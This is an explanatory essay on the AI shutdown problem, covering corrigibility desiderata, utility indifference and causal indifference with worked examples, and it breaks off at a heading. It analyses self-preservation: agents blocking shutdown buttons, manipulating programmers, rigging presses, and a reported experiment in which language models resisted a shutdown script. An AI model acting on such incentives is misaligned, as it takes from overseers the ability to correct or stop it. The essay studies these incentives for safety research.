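# How proposed solutions to the AI shutdown problem define a useful agent

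## The shutdown problem and why it needs a usefulness condition

The shutdown problem is how to design an artificial agent that lets people switch it off and is still useful while it runs. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave the problem its usual form. An agent has a shutdown button that its programmers may or may not press, and the agent should neither prevent the press nor cause it. Shutdown is the bluntest form of correction, and they use the button as a simple model of corrigibility, their word for an agent's cooperation with people who want to correct it. They did not expect real machines to have literal shutdown buttons.

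An agent is shutdownable if it shuts down when people ask it to and does not try to prevent or cause the request. This is easy to achieve on its own, so every serious proposal adds a usefulness condition, which specifies how well the agent must perform apart from its shutdown behaviour. The condition is the last of five requirements in the 2015 paper, and *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) words it as pursuing goals "competently". Much of the difficulty of the shutdown problem depends on how a proposal defines this condition.

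### Agents, policies and expected utility

An agent in this literature is a system that acts in an environment over a series of steps. At each step the agent takes an action, and that action and the environment's current state determine the probabilities of the next state. With a numerical reward for each step, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less, this becomes a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. The agent's complete rule of behaviour is its policy. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) defines a policy as a function that gives the probability of each action in every state, and identifies the agent with its policy. One can then ask whether a policy resists shutdown without settling what goes on inside the machine.

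A trajectory is one possible sequence of states and actions in the agent's life, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. An agent seldom knows which trajectory will follow from an action, so it treats each action as a lottery, which is a probability distribution over trajectories. In Thornley's framework, these probabilities are the agent's own beliefs, which may be wrong.

A utility function assigns a number to each trajectory, higher for better. The expected utility of an action *a* is the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely each trajectory *t* is if the agent takes *a*:

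EU(*a*) = Σ p(*t* | *a*) × U(*t*)

An expected utility maximizer takes whichever action makes this sum largest. When Thornley says that such an agent "wants" or "believes" something, he means only that it acts as if it did, just as a chess program acts as if it valued rooks above knights.

### Why an agent may gain from avoiding shutdown

Suppose that an agent's utility depends on how much of some task it completes. It can't complete any more once it is off, so actions that make it more likely to keep running tend to raise its expected utility, whatever the task is. Soares and colleagues conclude that almost any utility function gives an agent a reason to prevent its own shutdown. A simple program has no way to act on this reason, but it starts to matter when an agent is capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, guarding the shutdown button, talking the programmers out of pressing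 it, or building a second agent that has no button.

The scope of this argument is disputed. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have several goals, possibly including respect for human wishes. Staying on could then serve one goal while setting back its goals as a whole. We can't infer what the agent would do on balance without assuming what its goals are and how much weight each has.

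The evidence from existing systems is also limited. Thorstad examines an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and announced partway through that the next request for a problem would run a shutdown script. Three models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4, where it took much more emphatic wording to reach 2%. A team at DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining to them how to shut down, or why. Thorstad objects that this is one harmless task, that the persistent resistance was concentrated in one model, and that the experiment supports no strong conclusion about catastrophes. That seems right, but the usefulness question needs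 only the much weaker premise that an agent that values only output will sometimes get more of it by interfering with its shutdown button. Thorstad's objections don't undermine that premise.

### Shutdownability alone is easy

A machine that does nothing is shutdownable. It never prevents anyone from pressing its shutdown button, never causes anyone to press it, and has no activity to stop if someone does.

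Gunter and colleagues describe an agent that switches itself off at the first opportunity, a design they take from a 2016 paper by Martin and colleagues. Every state has a negative reward except the shutdown state, which has a reward of zero and which the agent cannot leave. If each step has a reward of −1 (ignoring discounting), ten steps of work total −10 and immediate shutdown totals 0, so an agent that knows its environment shuts down immediately. Gunter and colleagues call such an agent fairly safe but "not very useful". Even its safety depends on its being able to switch itself off. If only people can do that, the same rewards give it a reason to make them do so, which violates the second half of the definition. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) defend AIs whose only final goal is shutdown and argue that the worry about such AIs manipulating people into shutting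 them down can be met, but anyone who builds such a system still has to get it to do some work first.

Some machines are shutdownable and perform their tasks well, but for a reason that does not generalize to more capable agents. Thornley's example is MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. MuZero plays well, and whether it shuts down depends only on what people want, because it has no knowledge that they could shut it down and no means of stopping them. An agent with web access, a budget and a working understanding of its own situation may have both. The shutdown problem concerns these more capable agents, so the safety of a less capable machine does not solve it.

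Critics of safety proposals warn that an agent can be made safe in a way that makes it useless. *Safe but useless* compares this to wrapping the blades of a pair of scissors in foam rubber, which prevents injuries but also stops the scissors from cutting paper. Developers also don't have to build the safe version, and Thornley notes that if the best available design is shutdownable but not useful, they may choose to build useful agents that aren't shutdownable. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) likewise ties the adoption of corrigible goals to competitive performance. It gives the example of myopic goals, which cover the state of the world at most one step ahead. Such goals are often corrigible, but they make the agent perform worse. Thorstad calls this kind of loss a safety tax.

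### Three questions to ask of a usefulness condition

Proposals can define "useful" quite differently, so an agent may have to do much more work to count as useful under one than under another. Most of these differences show up in the answers to three questions.

A usefulness condition compares an agent's performance with some standard, which may be the best that any policy could achieve, the best that a policy could achieve without touching the shutdown button, or a fixed level. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) uses a fixed level. It defines a policy as beneficial if the human's expected utility under it is at least zero, where zero stands for a neutral outcome. This is a reasonable test of whether an agent does harm, but a very weak test of usefulness, because an agent that always shuts down passes it as long as shutting down does the human no harm.

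Thornley's usefulness condition requires competence at least while nobody is commanding the agent to shut down. Read literally, that includes the period before any command, when the agent could interfere with the shutdown button. If the agent must perform as well as possible during that period, and interfering improves its performance, the condition requires the agent to interfere. A narrower condition might cover only the agent's choices after it is settled whether the button is pressed. Thorstad instead narrows the shutdown requirement, demanding good shutdown behaviour only when the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe.

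Whether an agent counts as useful depends on whose measure is used. Carey and Everitt give the example of a future chatbot whose training rewards it for the time people spend talking to it. A conversation could succeed by that measure even if the user would rather have ended it an hour ago and considers it a loss. Soares and colleagues take the agent's ordinary goal from the programmers but describe it as a first attempt that may contain mistakes, and those possible mistakes are the main reason for having a shutdown button. If the goal is faulty, it is not obvious that the programmers should want the agent to score highly on it.

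### A running example

A numerical example makes these differences easier to see. An agent starting a job will produce 4 units of output if it is not shut down early and 2 if it is. If it leaves its shutdown button alone, there is a 50% chance that someone presses it early. The agent can instead block the button, which cuts the chance of early shutdown to 10% but reduces its output by 0.5 units in either case.

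| | Leave the button alone | Block the button |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of early shutdown | 50% | 10% |
| Output after early shutdown | 2 | 1.5 |
| Output without early shutdown | 4 | 3.5 |
| Expected output | 3 | 3.3 |

The bottom row is the expected-utility sum, with output in the place of utility:

Leave: (0.5 × 2) + (0.5 × 4) = 3

Block: (0.1 × 1.5) + (0.9 × 3.5) = 3.3

A usefulness condition that requires the highest expected output therefore requires the agent to block its button, even though blocking leaves it with half a unit less in either event. Blocking shifts 40 percentage points of probability from the 2-unit outcome to the 4-unit outcome, which adds 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 units to expected output. The agent therefore does better on average by blocking whenever the loss from blocking is less than 0.8 units. This result doesn't depend on the agent fearing death or being hostile to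 the programmers.

The set-up follows Thornley, whose agents choose between leaving the button alone, trying to prevent the press and trying to cause it, each with its own probability that the press happens. Here the agent has no reason to cause the press, because making early shutdown certain would produce only 2 units, even if doing so took no resources. With other numbers it could have a reason, for instance if it expected to do worse by carrying on than by stopping.

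Whether leaving the button alone and blocking it each count as useful depends on the answers to the three questions. Both actions pass if the agent only has to produce more than zero output, but only blocking passes if the agent has to match the best available average. If the condition applies only after the chance to block has passed, it doesn't affect the choice between them, and an agent that leaves the button alone and then works as hard as it can fully satisfies it. The result also depends on how output is measured. The table counts units as the agent's task defines them, but people who press the button early may do so because they have noticed that the later units are harmful.

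### What an impossibility result is

Several of the best-known contributions to this subject are impossibility results. An impossibility result is a theorem showing that certain conditions on an agent cannot all hold together, or can do so only in rare cases. The running example contains a miniature one. Take three conditions:

- The agent never gives up output to make a shutdown request less likely.
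- The agent always takes the action with the highest expected output.
- The agent sometimes faces the choice in the table.

No agent meets all of them. When the choice in the table comes up, the second condition requires blocking and the first forbids it.

A theorem like this shows that the conditions can't all hold together, but not which one to drop. Dropping the first produces an agent that is productive but not shutdownable. The third can be removed if the designers make blocking impossible, make it take more than 0.8 units, or keep the agent ignorant of the option (MuZero's situation). The second, the usefulness condition, can also be changed. If it required the highest expected output only among actions that do not interfere with the button, leaving the button alone would satisfy it and the contradiction would disappear.

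Thornley proves three much more general theorems and treats their conditions as a checklist. We should be no more confident that an agent will leave its shutdown button alone than we are that it violates at least one of the conditions. Violating one may not be enough, so for each condition he asks whether developers could feasibly train a useful agent to violate it, and whether the violation would help keep the agent shutdownable. Usefulness can matter even when a condition does not mention it. For example, one condition requires the agent to think at least one step ahead. The theorem would not apply to an agent that failed to do so, but Thornley finds it hard to see how such an agent could be useful.

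Weakening the usefulness condition also has a drawback, because the agent may still have to block its button when the stakes are higher. Suppose the condition requires at least 90% of the best available expected output. In the running example, the agent can leave its button alone and pass, since 3 is about 91% of 3.3. Now suppose the job is worth 20 units instead of 4 if it runs to the end, and everything else stays the same. Leaving the button alone yields 11 units on average, and blocking it yields 17.7. An agent that leaves its button alone now reaches only 62% of the best score, so it has to block the button to pass.

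## 2015: the requirement to "otherwise maximize" the normal utility function

The 2015 paper reduces the shutdown problem to three steps. The agent takes a first action (a₁), observes whether its programmers have pressed the shutdown button (o), and takes a second action (a₂). Soares and colleagues write the agent's utility as U(a₁, o, a₂), so it can depend on all three. When the agent chooses a₂, it knows whether the button was pressed, and it takes the a₂ that gives the highest U. When it chooses a₁, it knows only how likely a press is after each possible a₁. It predicts which a₂ it would choose in each case and picks the a₁ with the highest expected U. In the running example, the agent can leave the button alone or block it as its first action, then carry on with the job or shut down as its second.

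The programmers start with two utility functions. The normal utility function, U_N, describes what the agent should achieve while no one has pressed the shutdown button. The shutdown utility function, U_S, rewards shutting down once someone has pressed it. Soares and colleagues assume that the programmers already have a U_S, which they admit is unrealistic. An agent halfway through putting up a building might endanger people nearby if it let go of its heavy machinery immediately. If it had to take down everything it had started, parts of the agent might need to keep running for days. The researchers leave aside the problem of specifying U_S and ask how to combine U_N and U_S into a single function U that the agent can maximize throughout.

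### The five desiderata

Soares and colleagues list five requirements for U, which they call desiderata:

1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent the press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or to cause the press in some other way.
4. U gives it an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
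5. Otherwise, the agent maximizes U_N.

The fifth, the usefulness condition, is demanding because it requires the agent to maximize the programmers' own utility function, U_N. Thorstad keeps the word "otherwise" but requires only competence. *Corrigibility Transformation* paraphrases the requirement as optimizing "some utility function", which drops the link to what the programmers were trying to achieve.

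### What "otherwise" could cover

Soares and colleagues never define "otherwise", and near the end of the paper they ask what it should mean. The word has at least three possible readings, which set different requirements for the agent.

"Otherwise" could mean "once the agent has seen that the button is unpressed". The fifth requirement then applies only to the second action. This is easy to satisfy, but an agent could ruin half the job with its first action, do the best it can with what remains, and still pass.

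"Otherwise" could also include the time before anyone knows whether the button will be pressed. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, an informal explanation of the 2015 results, takes this view and requires the first action to maximize what the agent can achieve if the button stays unpressed, regardless of how the action affects the chance of a press. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, formalizes a similar idea. In every state where the button is unpressed, the agent must act exactly as an agent with the normal reward function would, though Holtman allows for a correction term in that function.

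If the requirement also covers the first action, which action it recommends depends on what the agent assumes about the press. Suppose that U_N is output. If the agent uses its real estimates, blocking has the higher expected output, as before, and the fifth requirement contradicts the second. If it calculates as though the button will not be pressed, leaving the button alone yields 4 units and blocking yields 3.5, so the contradiction disappears. Soares and colleagues rely on this no-press assumption when they credit one of their own designs with meeting the fifth requirement.

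Finally, "otherwise" could mean "wherever the other four requirements leave a choice". U_N then ranks only the options that those four allow, and blocking is not one of them. The agent in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) works this way, maximizing task utility subject to the safety criteria. This is probably the most natural reading of the word at the end of a list, and by definition it prevents direct conflict between U_N and the other requirements.

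The fifth requirement doesn't settle how much U_N the agent should give up for the sake of the other four. Suppose the agent is writing control software for construction machinery, and extra work would make the machinery obey shutdown commands too. The fourth requirement favours the extra work but doesn't specify how much is enough. Soares and colleagues see a tension between the fourth and fifth requirements and leave it open. They reject the answer "at all costs" because an agent that followed it would spend valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down.

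### Paying a constant for shutdown

The simplest way to combine the two functions is to give the agent a utility of U_N if no one presses the button, a constant *c* if someone presses it and the agent shuts down, and less than *c* if someone presses it and the agent carries on. Whatever the value of *c*, an agent with this U shuts down after a press and maximizes U_N if there is no press. The first requirement therefore always holds, and so does the fifth if it covers only the second action, so any problem must come from the first action.

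If the programmers added 100 to every value of U_S, an agent with only that utility function would behave the same way, because its ranking of the options would not change. But when U_S is combined with U_N, the size of those values matters a great deal, because the agent compares *c* with the utility it could get by working.

In the running example, *c* replaces the output that the agent produces before an early shutdown, so those 2 units (or 1.5 after blocking) no longer count. Suppose that the agent also has a third option: it can spend 0.5 units to raise the chance of a press from 50% to 90%. The expected utilities are then:

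| First action | Formula | *c* = 2 | *c* = 4 | *c* = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the button alone | (0.5 × 4) + 0.5*c* | 3 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Block the button | (0.9 × 3.5) + 0.1*c* | 3.35 | 3.55 | 3.65 |
| Cause the press | (0.1 × 3.5) + 0.9*c* | 2.15 | 3.95 | 4.85 |

The agent blocks the button when *c* is 2, leaves it alone when *c* is 4, and tries to get someone to press it when *c* is 5.

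### Theorems 1 and 2

Theorem 1 generalizes the first of these results. It states that if an action is worse as measured by U_N but makes a press less likely, the agent prefers it to leaving the button alone when *c* is low enough.

To prove it, let *v* be the U_N that the agent gets if it leaves the button alone and no one presses it, and let *q* be the chance that no one does. Blocking costs *k* units and raises that chance by *d*. The two expected utilities are:

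Leave: *qv* + (1 − *q*)*c*

Block: (*q* + *d*)(*v* − *k*) + (1 − *q* − *d*)*c*

Subtracting the first from the second gives the advantage of blocking:

*d*(*v* − *c*) − (*q* + *d*)*k*

The first term is the gain from moving probability *d* from an outcome worth *c* to an outcome worth *v*. The second is the expected cost of blocking, which the agent bears only if no one presses the button, since a press pays *c* regardless. The total is positive, and the agent blocks, whenever

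*c* < *v* − (*q* + *d*)*k*/*d*

The right-hand side is a fixed number, so there are always values of *c* below it, which completes the proof. In the running example, the threshold is 4 − (0.9 × 0.5)/0.4 = 2.875.

Theorem 2 is the mirror image. If *c* is high enough, the agent prefers a costly action that makes the press more likely. When an action costs *k* and lowers the chance of no press by *d*, its advantage over leaving the button alone is

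*d*(*c* − *v*) − (*q* − *d*)*k*

This is positive whenever *c* is greater than *v* + (*q* − *d*)*k*/*d*, which equals 4 + (0.1 × 0.5)/0.4 = 4.125 in the running example. Soares and colleagues consider this failure potentially very dangerous. An agent that can't reach its own button might do harm on purpose so that the programmers press it.

The agent in the example therefore leaves its button alone only if *c* lies between 2.875 and 4.125. This range extends much farther below 4 than above it because manipulation itself reduces the agent's utility only when the button stays unpressed, which happens 90% of the time after the agent blocks the press and 10% of the time after it causes the press. If the agent could make the press certain, manipulation itself would never reduce its utility, and any *c* above 4 would be too high.

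The safe range for *c* also narrows as the agent loses less utility by manipulating its programmers. If manipulation loses it *k* units and the probabilities are unchanged, the range runs from 4 − 2.25*k* to 4 + 0.25*k*, which is 3.775 to 4.025 when *k* is 0.1 and 3.9775 to 4.0025 when *k* is 0.01. A more capable agent will presumably find ways to influence its programmers that lose it less utility, so the margin for error in *c* is smallest for the agents that people would most want to control. When *k* is 0, the range shrinks to *c* = 4, and even then the agent has no reason to refrain from manipulation, since all three actions have an expected utility of 4.

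*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* derives the same results from casino gambles, so they don't depend on anything specific to AI or shutdown. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a gambler gets the contents of a red box or a blue box, and each box holds $100. The casino offers to raise the chance of red to 75% if the gambler lets it cut the amount in the blue box to $90. The gambler should refuse, because the expected payout would fall from $100 to $97.50. When both outcomes pay the same, changing the odds gains nothing, so the gambler shouldn't give up any money to change them.

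The theorems also don't correspond exactly to manipulation. An agent might take extra trouble to make a new subagent obey shutdown commands, which might reassure the programmers and make them less likely to press the button. Theorem 1 applies to this action because it reduces U_N somewhat and makes a press less likely, but nobody would object to it.

### What the theorems leave open

Theorems 1 and 2 concern one way of combining U_N and U_S, and they do not prove that the five desiderata are inconsistent. The running example is a counterexample to inconsistency. With *c* = 4, the agent shuts down after a press, gives up nothing to prevent or cause one, and maximizes U_N when there is none. Its first action is also the best one by U_N, assuming no press will come. The fourth requirement doesn't apply because the example has no subagents. Thornley cites the 2015 theorems, along with his own,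 as making the difficulty of the shutdown problem precise, but Theorems 1 and 2 do that only for agents that receive a constant utility for shutting down.

Other combinations fall outside both theorems. *Introducing Corrigibility (an FAI research subfield)* (So8res, 2014) announced the paper on the forum LessWrong, where So8res is Soares's username, and one such combination soon came up in the discussion underneath. It gives the agent the utility of the case that actually occurs, plus the utility the agent would have expected in the other case if something outside its control had set the button the other way. In the running example, leaving the button alone is worth 4 + *c* whether or not anyone presses it, and blocking it or causing the press is worth 3.5 + *c*, so the agent leaves the button alone for every value of *c*.

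Soares wrote that this method "does seem to fulfill all the desiderata", but expected it to have some undesirable property nobody had noticed yet. Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's four authors, found one. Suppose a press is certain, and someone offers the agent a deal in which it gives up 1 unit of U_N now and receives 2 units if the button counts as unpressed. The agent is sure to lose 1 unit, but it accepts because its utility includes the imagined case without a press, where it comes out 1 unit ahead. Soares agreed that at least one version of the deal would work. The agent still shuts down on request, but it gives away U_N for nothing, which is hard to reconcile with maximizing U_N wherever the other requirements don't apply.

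Several later papers claim to meet most or all of the list. Holtman claims all five items, given some constraints on the agent's environment, but for the fourth assumes that capable agents will want to keep control of the subagents they build. *Corrigibility Transformation* claims all but the fourth, which it deals with in an extension. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* has a theorem for the same four items in a single step. Theorems 1 and 2 don't rule out any of these claims, but each needs to be checked separately.

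### Setting the constant in advance

A safe *c* was easy to find in the running example because every number was known. Soares and colleagues set *c* equal to the highest U_N that the agent could obtain with the button unpressed, which here is 4. If the job is worth 20 units instead, the safe range becomes 18.875 to 20.125, and an agent with *c* = 4 blocks its button. To choose *c*, the programmers would have to know before the agent started how well it could do. They would also have to hope that its prospects didn't change later, since good luck can leave *c* too low and bad luck can leave it too high.

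Holtman shows the same balance in a simulated car factory. The agent earns 2 for every petrol car until people press a button to stop petrol production. After that, it loses 2 for every petrol car and does better building electric ones. At any step it can build 9 cars instead of 10 and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. Holtman varied the reward for an electric car after the press from 0.5 to 3.5, in steps of 0.5. The agent lobbied for a later press when the reward was 1.5 or less, and for an earlier one when it was 2.5 or more. It didn't lobby when the reward was 2, the same as it had earned for each petrol car before the press.

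People could wait until they press the button to choose this reward, but then the agent would have a reason to lobby them about the amount. Holtman credits Armstrong with the idea behind utility indifference, which is to have the agent calculate the balancing reward itself instead when they press the button.

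## Maximizing the normal utility function as if shutdown could never occur

Utility indifference is older than the five desiderata. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines an AI whose motives nobody fully understands and a person ready to detonate explosives that will destroy it at the first hint of defection. The detonator alone doesn't make the AI safe, because the AI can take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong therefore has a quantum measurement inside the trigger decide whether the explosives go off, and corrects the AI's utility so that both results of the measurement are worth the same to it.

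A commenter on the forum post *AI indifference through utility manipulation* noticed that the corrected AI would act as if it were certain of the measurement's outcome. The commenter had considered changing the AI's probabilities directly, but that AI might later see an event it thought impossible. Changing the utility avoids this because the AI keeps its accurate beliefs.

### The correction term

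Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, applies indifference to agents that learn their values from people. Such an agent has a reason to manipulate the learning process, because the values it learns may conflict with the ones it has now. Soares and colleagues adapt the technique to the shutdown button. Their agent has the following utility function:

U = U_N, if no one presses the button

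U = U_S + f(a₁), if someone does

The correction term f depends on the agent's first action:

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

Here E[U_N | no press; a₁] is the value of U_N the agent expects if it takes action a₁ and no one presses the button. This first part of f is a bonus that compensates the agent for what it would have achieved without a press, so the agent has no reason to prevent one. The second part is a penalty that subtracts the U_S the agent expects, so the agent has no reason to cause a press.

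The term f is the same for every second action, so it can't change which one is best. The definition is therefore not circular, even though f depends on what the agent will do second and the agent chooses its second action by U, which contains f. After a press, the agent takes the action with the highest U_S. This is Theorem 3, and it satisfies the first desideratum.

To see how the agent chooses its first action, write out its expected utility:

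E[U; a₁] = P(no press) × E[U_N | no press; a₁] + P(press) × (E[U_S | press; a₁] + f(a₁))

Substituting the definition of f turns the last bracket into E[U_N | no press; a₁]. Both cases are now worth the same amount, and their probabilities add up to 1, so

E[U; a₁] = E[U_N | no press; a₁]

The probability that the button is pressed no longer appears. Theorem 4 follows immediately: the agent prefers whichever of any two first actions has the higher expected U_N given that the button is not pressed.

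In the running example, let U_S be 1 for a proper shutdown. Then f is 3 if the agent leaves the button alone and 2.5 if it blocks the button, and the expected utilities are:

Leave: (0.5 × 4) + 0.5 × (1 + 3) = 4

Block: (0.9 × 3.5) + 0.1 × (1 + 2.5) = 3.5

Spending 0.5 units to cause a press also scores 3.5, so the agent leaves the button alone. If the job is worth 20 units instead of 4, leaving the button alone scores 20 and blocking it scores 19.5. The programmers would have to adjust a constant compensation for this change, but here they don't have to adjust anything.

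The calculation has to use the agent's own estimates. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, assume that the agent's model of the world is correct, but add that if it isn't, designers should apply the methods to the agent's model rather than the true one. A correction that balanced the two cases at the true odds could look unbalanced to an agent with different beliefs, which would again have a reason to interfere. An agent that takes many actions also needs a bonus and a penalty for every partial history, since its prospects change as it works.

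### An exact meaning for "otherwise"

By Theorem 5, the agent chooses its first action exactly as a U_N maximizer would if it believed that no one would press the button. If no one presses it, the agent also chooses its second action exactly as a U_N maximizer would.

Maximizing U_N as if shutdown could never occur gives the fifth desideratum an exact meaning. From its first action onwards, the agent must achieve the highest expected U_N given that the shutdown button is not pressed. Theorems 1 and 2 don't apply, because the utility added for shutdown varies with the first action. Work on safe interruptibility later extended this standard to agents that learn.

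The agent acts as if it believed the button would not be pressed, even though in the running example it correctly estimates the chance of a press at 50%. Its utility function makes that estimate irrelevant. Armstrong and O'Rourke explain the equivalence with the example of someone who is certain that a coin will land tails and so will bet on tails at any odds. A person who has no idea how the coin will land will do the same if they receive a fixed amount for heads regardless of their bet, because the bet then matters only if the coin lands tails.

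They prove that the two kinds of agent always behave alike if the agent can't influence the event. Any constant utility for shutdown would then be enough. Soares and colleagues need the term f because their agent can influence whether the shutdown button is pressed.

### The conflict with the fourth desideratum

The agent that writes control software for construction machinery illustrates a drawback of this exactness. Suppose ordinary software leaves the machinery running after someone presses the shutdown button, and the agent can make the machinery stoppable by giving up 0.01 units of output. Let U_S be 0 if everything comes to a safe halt and −1,000 if the machinery keeps running.

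| | Ordinary software | Stoppable machinery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| U_N without a press | 4 | 3.99 |
| U_S after a press | −1,000 | 0 |
| Correction f | 1,004 | 3.99 |
| Total utility after a press | 4 | 3.99 |

The agent writes the ordinary software, and would do so even if U_S were −1,000,000 when the machinery kept running, because f cancels the whole loss. Theorem 6 generalizes this result. If one action is better by U_N given no press and another is better by U_S given a press, the agent takes the first, no matter how small its advantage in U_N or how large its disadvantage in U_S. The agent will therefore not give up any U_N to keep its successors shutdownable.

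Changing the details of f would not fix this, because a U_N maximizer that expected no press would also write the ordinary software, and any design that satisfies Theorem 5 must do the same. If the fifth desideratum requires that behaviour, it contradicts the fourth whenever making a successor shutdownable lowers expected U_N. If it instead means that U_N ranks only the options that the other four desiderata allow, the contradiction disappears, but the agent no longer acts exactly like a U_N maximizer before a press.

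The same issue came up when commenters debated Holtman's design under *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, a forum post by John Wentworth and David Lorell. A critic argued that an agent that acts like a pure U_N maximizer until the shutdown button is pressed has no incentive to make its successors shutdownable. A defender pointed to Holtman's simulation, in which the agent could have created a successor that resists shutdown but did not, yet also described the agent as indifferent between stoppable and unstoppable subagents. Indifference is not enough to satisfy the fourth desideratum, because an exactly indifferent agent should choose an unstoppable subagent if doing so saves it anything.

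### Preparing for shutdown and keeping the button

The agent does not prepare for an instruction to shut down, for the same reason. Carey and Everitt list this as a separate weakness of utility-indifferent agents.

We can add a third option to the running example, in which the agent leaves the button alone and saves its work as it goes. Saving reduces output by 0.1 units if no one presses the button, but leaves people with 3 usable units instead of 2 if someone does. At the real odds, saving raises expected output from 3 to (0.5 × 3.9) + (0.5 × 3) = 3.45. Blocking the button yields only 3.3, so saving has the highest expected output of the three options, and it involves no interference. But the utility-indifferent agent doesn't save, because it scores saving at 3.9 and not saving at 4.

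Early shutdown is likely here, and an agent that ignores it wastes work that people could have used. The loss grows with the chance that the button is pressed, so it would be greatest for early versions of a system, which people would presumably stop and correct often. The programmers can't fix this by making U_S reward saved work, because f would cancel that reward too.

The agent has no reason to preserve the button either. Under Theorem 4, it won't give up U_N to change the chance of a press, but it may still destroy the button for some other benefit. If blocking the button freed useful parts and raised output when the button isn't pressed from 4 to 4.1, the agent would block it, even though it has no interest in preventing a press.

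A cruder correction would give the agent a reason to avoid the button. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a system whose reward for shutting down equals the utility it would otherwise have expected after reaching the point where someone can press the button. This reward doesn't account for the utility the system could have gained by never reaching that point, so it may still do better by taking a route around the button or by turning itself into an agent that has none. In the paper's example, a slight penalty for avoiding the button is enough to make the system accept shutdown, but the result is brittle. The paper suggests instead rewarding the system with the utility it would expect if it avoided shutdown altogether.

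### The coin and the arm

The agent can also exploit the condition "given no press". Soares and colleagues imagine that the agent observes a coin toss and the state of its shutdown button. U_N is 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if tails. The agent can either just watch the coin or build a small mechanical arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails.

If the agent only watches, heads and tails remain equally likely given no press:

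Watch: (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 0) = 5

If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads:

Build the arm: (1 × 10) + (0 × 0) = 10

The agent builds the arm because its score depends only on the cases in which the button is unpressed. The arm doesn't make heads any more likely, but it ensures that the button is pressed whenever the coin lands tails, so only heads remains among those cases. After tails and a press, f gives the agent 10 units of compensation for a success that was never available.

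Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news," a phrase the philosopher David Lewis used in 1981 to criticize evidential decision theory. That theory recommends the action that would be the best news to learn one had taken, even if the action doesn't cause the good outcome. Theorem 4 doesn't prevent this manipulation because the arm raises expected U_N given no press. The problem didn't appear in the running example because each action's output without an early shutdown was fixed, so there were no unlucky cases for a press to remove.

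In this version, building the arm uses up nothing, and the actual average of U_N stays at 5. But the agent would still build the arm if doing so used up 4 units whether the coin landed heads or tails. Given no press, building it would then yield 6, which is more than the 5 the agent would get without it. The agent would actually get 6 after heads and −4 after tails, an average of 1. An agent that maximizes U_N perfectly by the standard of Theorem 5 can therefore lose most of the U_N it would otherwise have produced.

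The good outcome can also be arbitrarily unlikely. The agent could take a wild gamble and arrange for the button to be pressed unless it wins. If it couldn't reach the button itself, it might commit to doing something destructive after bad luck so that people would press it, which violates the third desideratum. If people instead tended to shut the agent down after events it counted as good news, it would have an incentive to change that tendency, which violates the second.

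### Replacing the condition with an intervention

Soares and colleagues suggest that some form of counterfactual reasoning might stop the agent from managing the news, but expect the problem with successors to be harder to fix. Later proposals use the do-operator from the theory of causation. E[U_N | no press] is the average over cases in which no one happens to press the button, while E[U_N | do(no press)] is the average if something outside the model prevented a press, whatever else happened. Preventing a press in this way gives no information about the coin, so the arm scores (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 0) = 5. That is the same as watching, so the agent won't give up any utility to build the arm.

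The intervention has to apply to the whole calculation. If the programmers changed only the expectations inside f, a press after tails would give the agent 5 instead of 10. The agent would still get 10 after heads, so building the arm would score 7.5 and watching would score only 5.

Carey and Everitt describe a fully causal version, which they credit to a 2016 proposal by Jessica Taylor. Causal indifference chooses the policy that maximizes

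E[U_N | do(no press)] + E[U_S | do(press)]

The agent considers one world in which the button stays up and another in which it goes down, and its actions cannot change the weight of either. Unlike f, this formula keeps U_S in the score, so the agent has a reason to prepare for shutdown. The table compares this formula with the earlier standards, giving each world half the weight and assuming that U_S counts the output that a proper shutdown leaves behind.

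| First action | Real expected output | Utility indifference | Causal indifference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the button alone | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Block the button | 3.3 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Leave it alone and save work | 3.45 | 3.9 | 3.45 |

The causally indifferent agent saves its work. It also makes the construction machinery stoppable, because the loss of 1,000 if the button is pressed far outweighs the gain of 0.01 if it isn't. Carey and Everitt conclude that causal indifference gives agents an incentive to prepare for shutdown and to avoid building subagents that ignore shutdown commands.

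It achieves this by giving up the exact version of the fifth desideratum. The agent now sacrifices some U_N for U_S, in an amount that depends on the scale of U_S. With the figures above, it would give up as much as 1,000 units to make the machinery stoppable. If the programmers divided every value of U_S by a million, it would give up no more than 0.001 units, which is less than the 0.01 required. Soares and colleagues asked how much an agent should give up to preserve its shutdown behaviour. Under causal indifference, the programmers answer that question when they choose the scale of U_S.

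The weights can also differ from the real probabilities. If the real chance of a press is 1%, saving work reduces expected output from 3.98 to about 3.89, but an agent with equal weights saves anyway. Updating the weights in response to the agent's own actions would restore its incentive to block the button. Neutrality+, a later condition, likewise ignores how the agent's choices affect when it shuts down.

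### Events that the agent cannot influence

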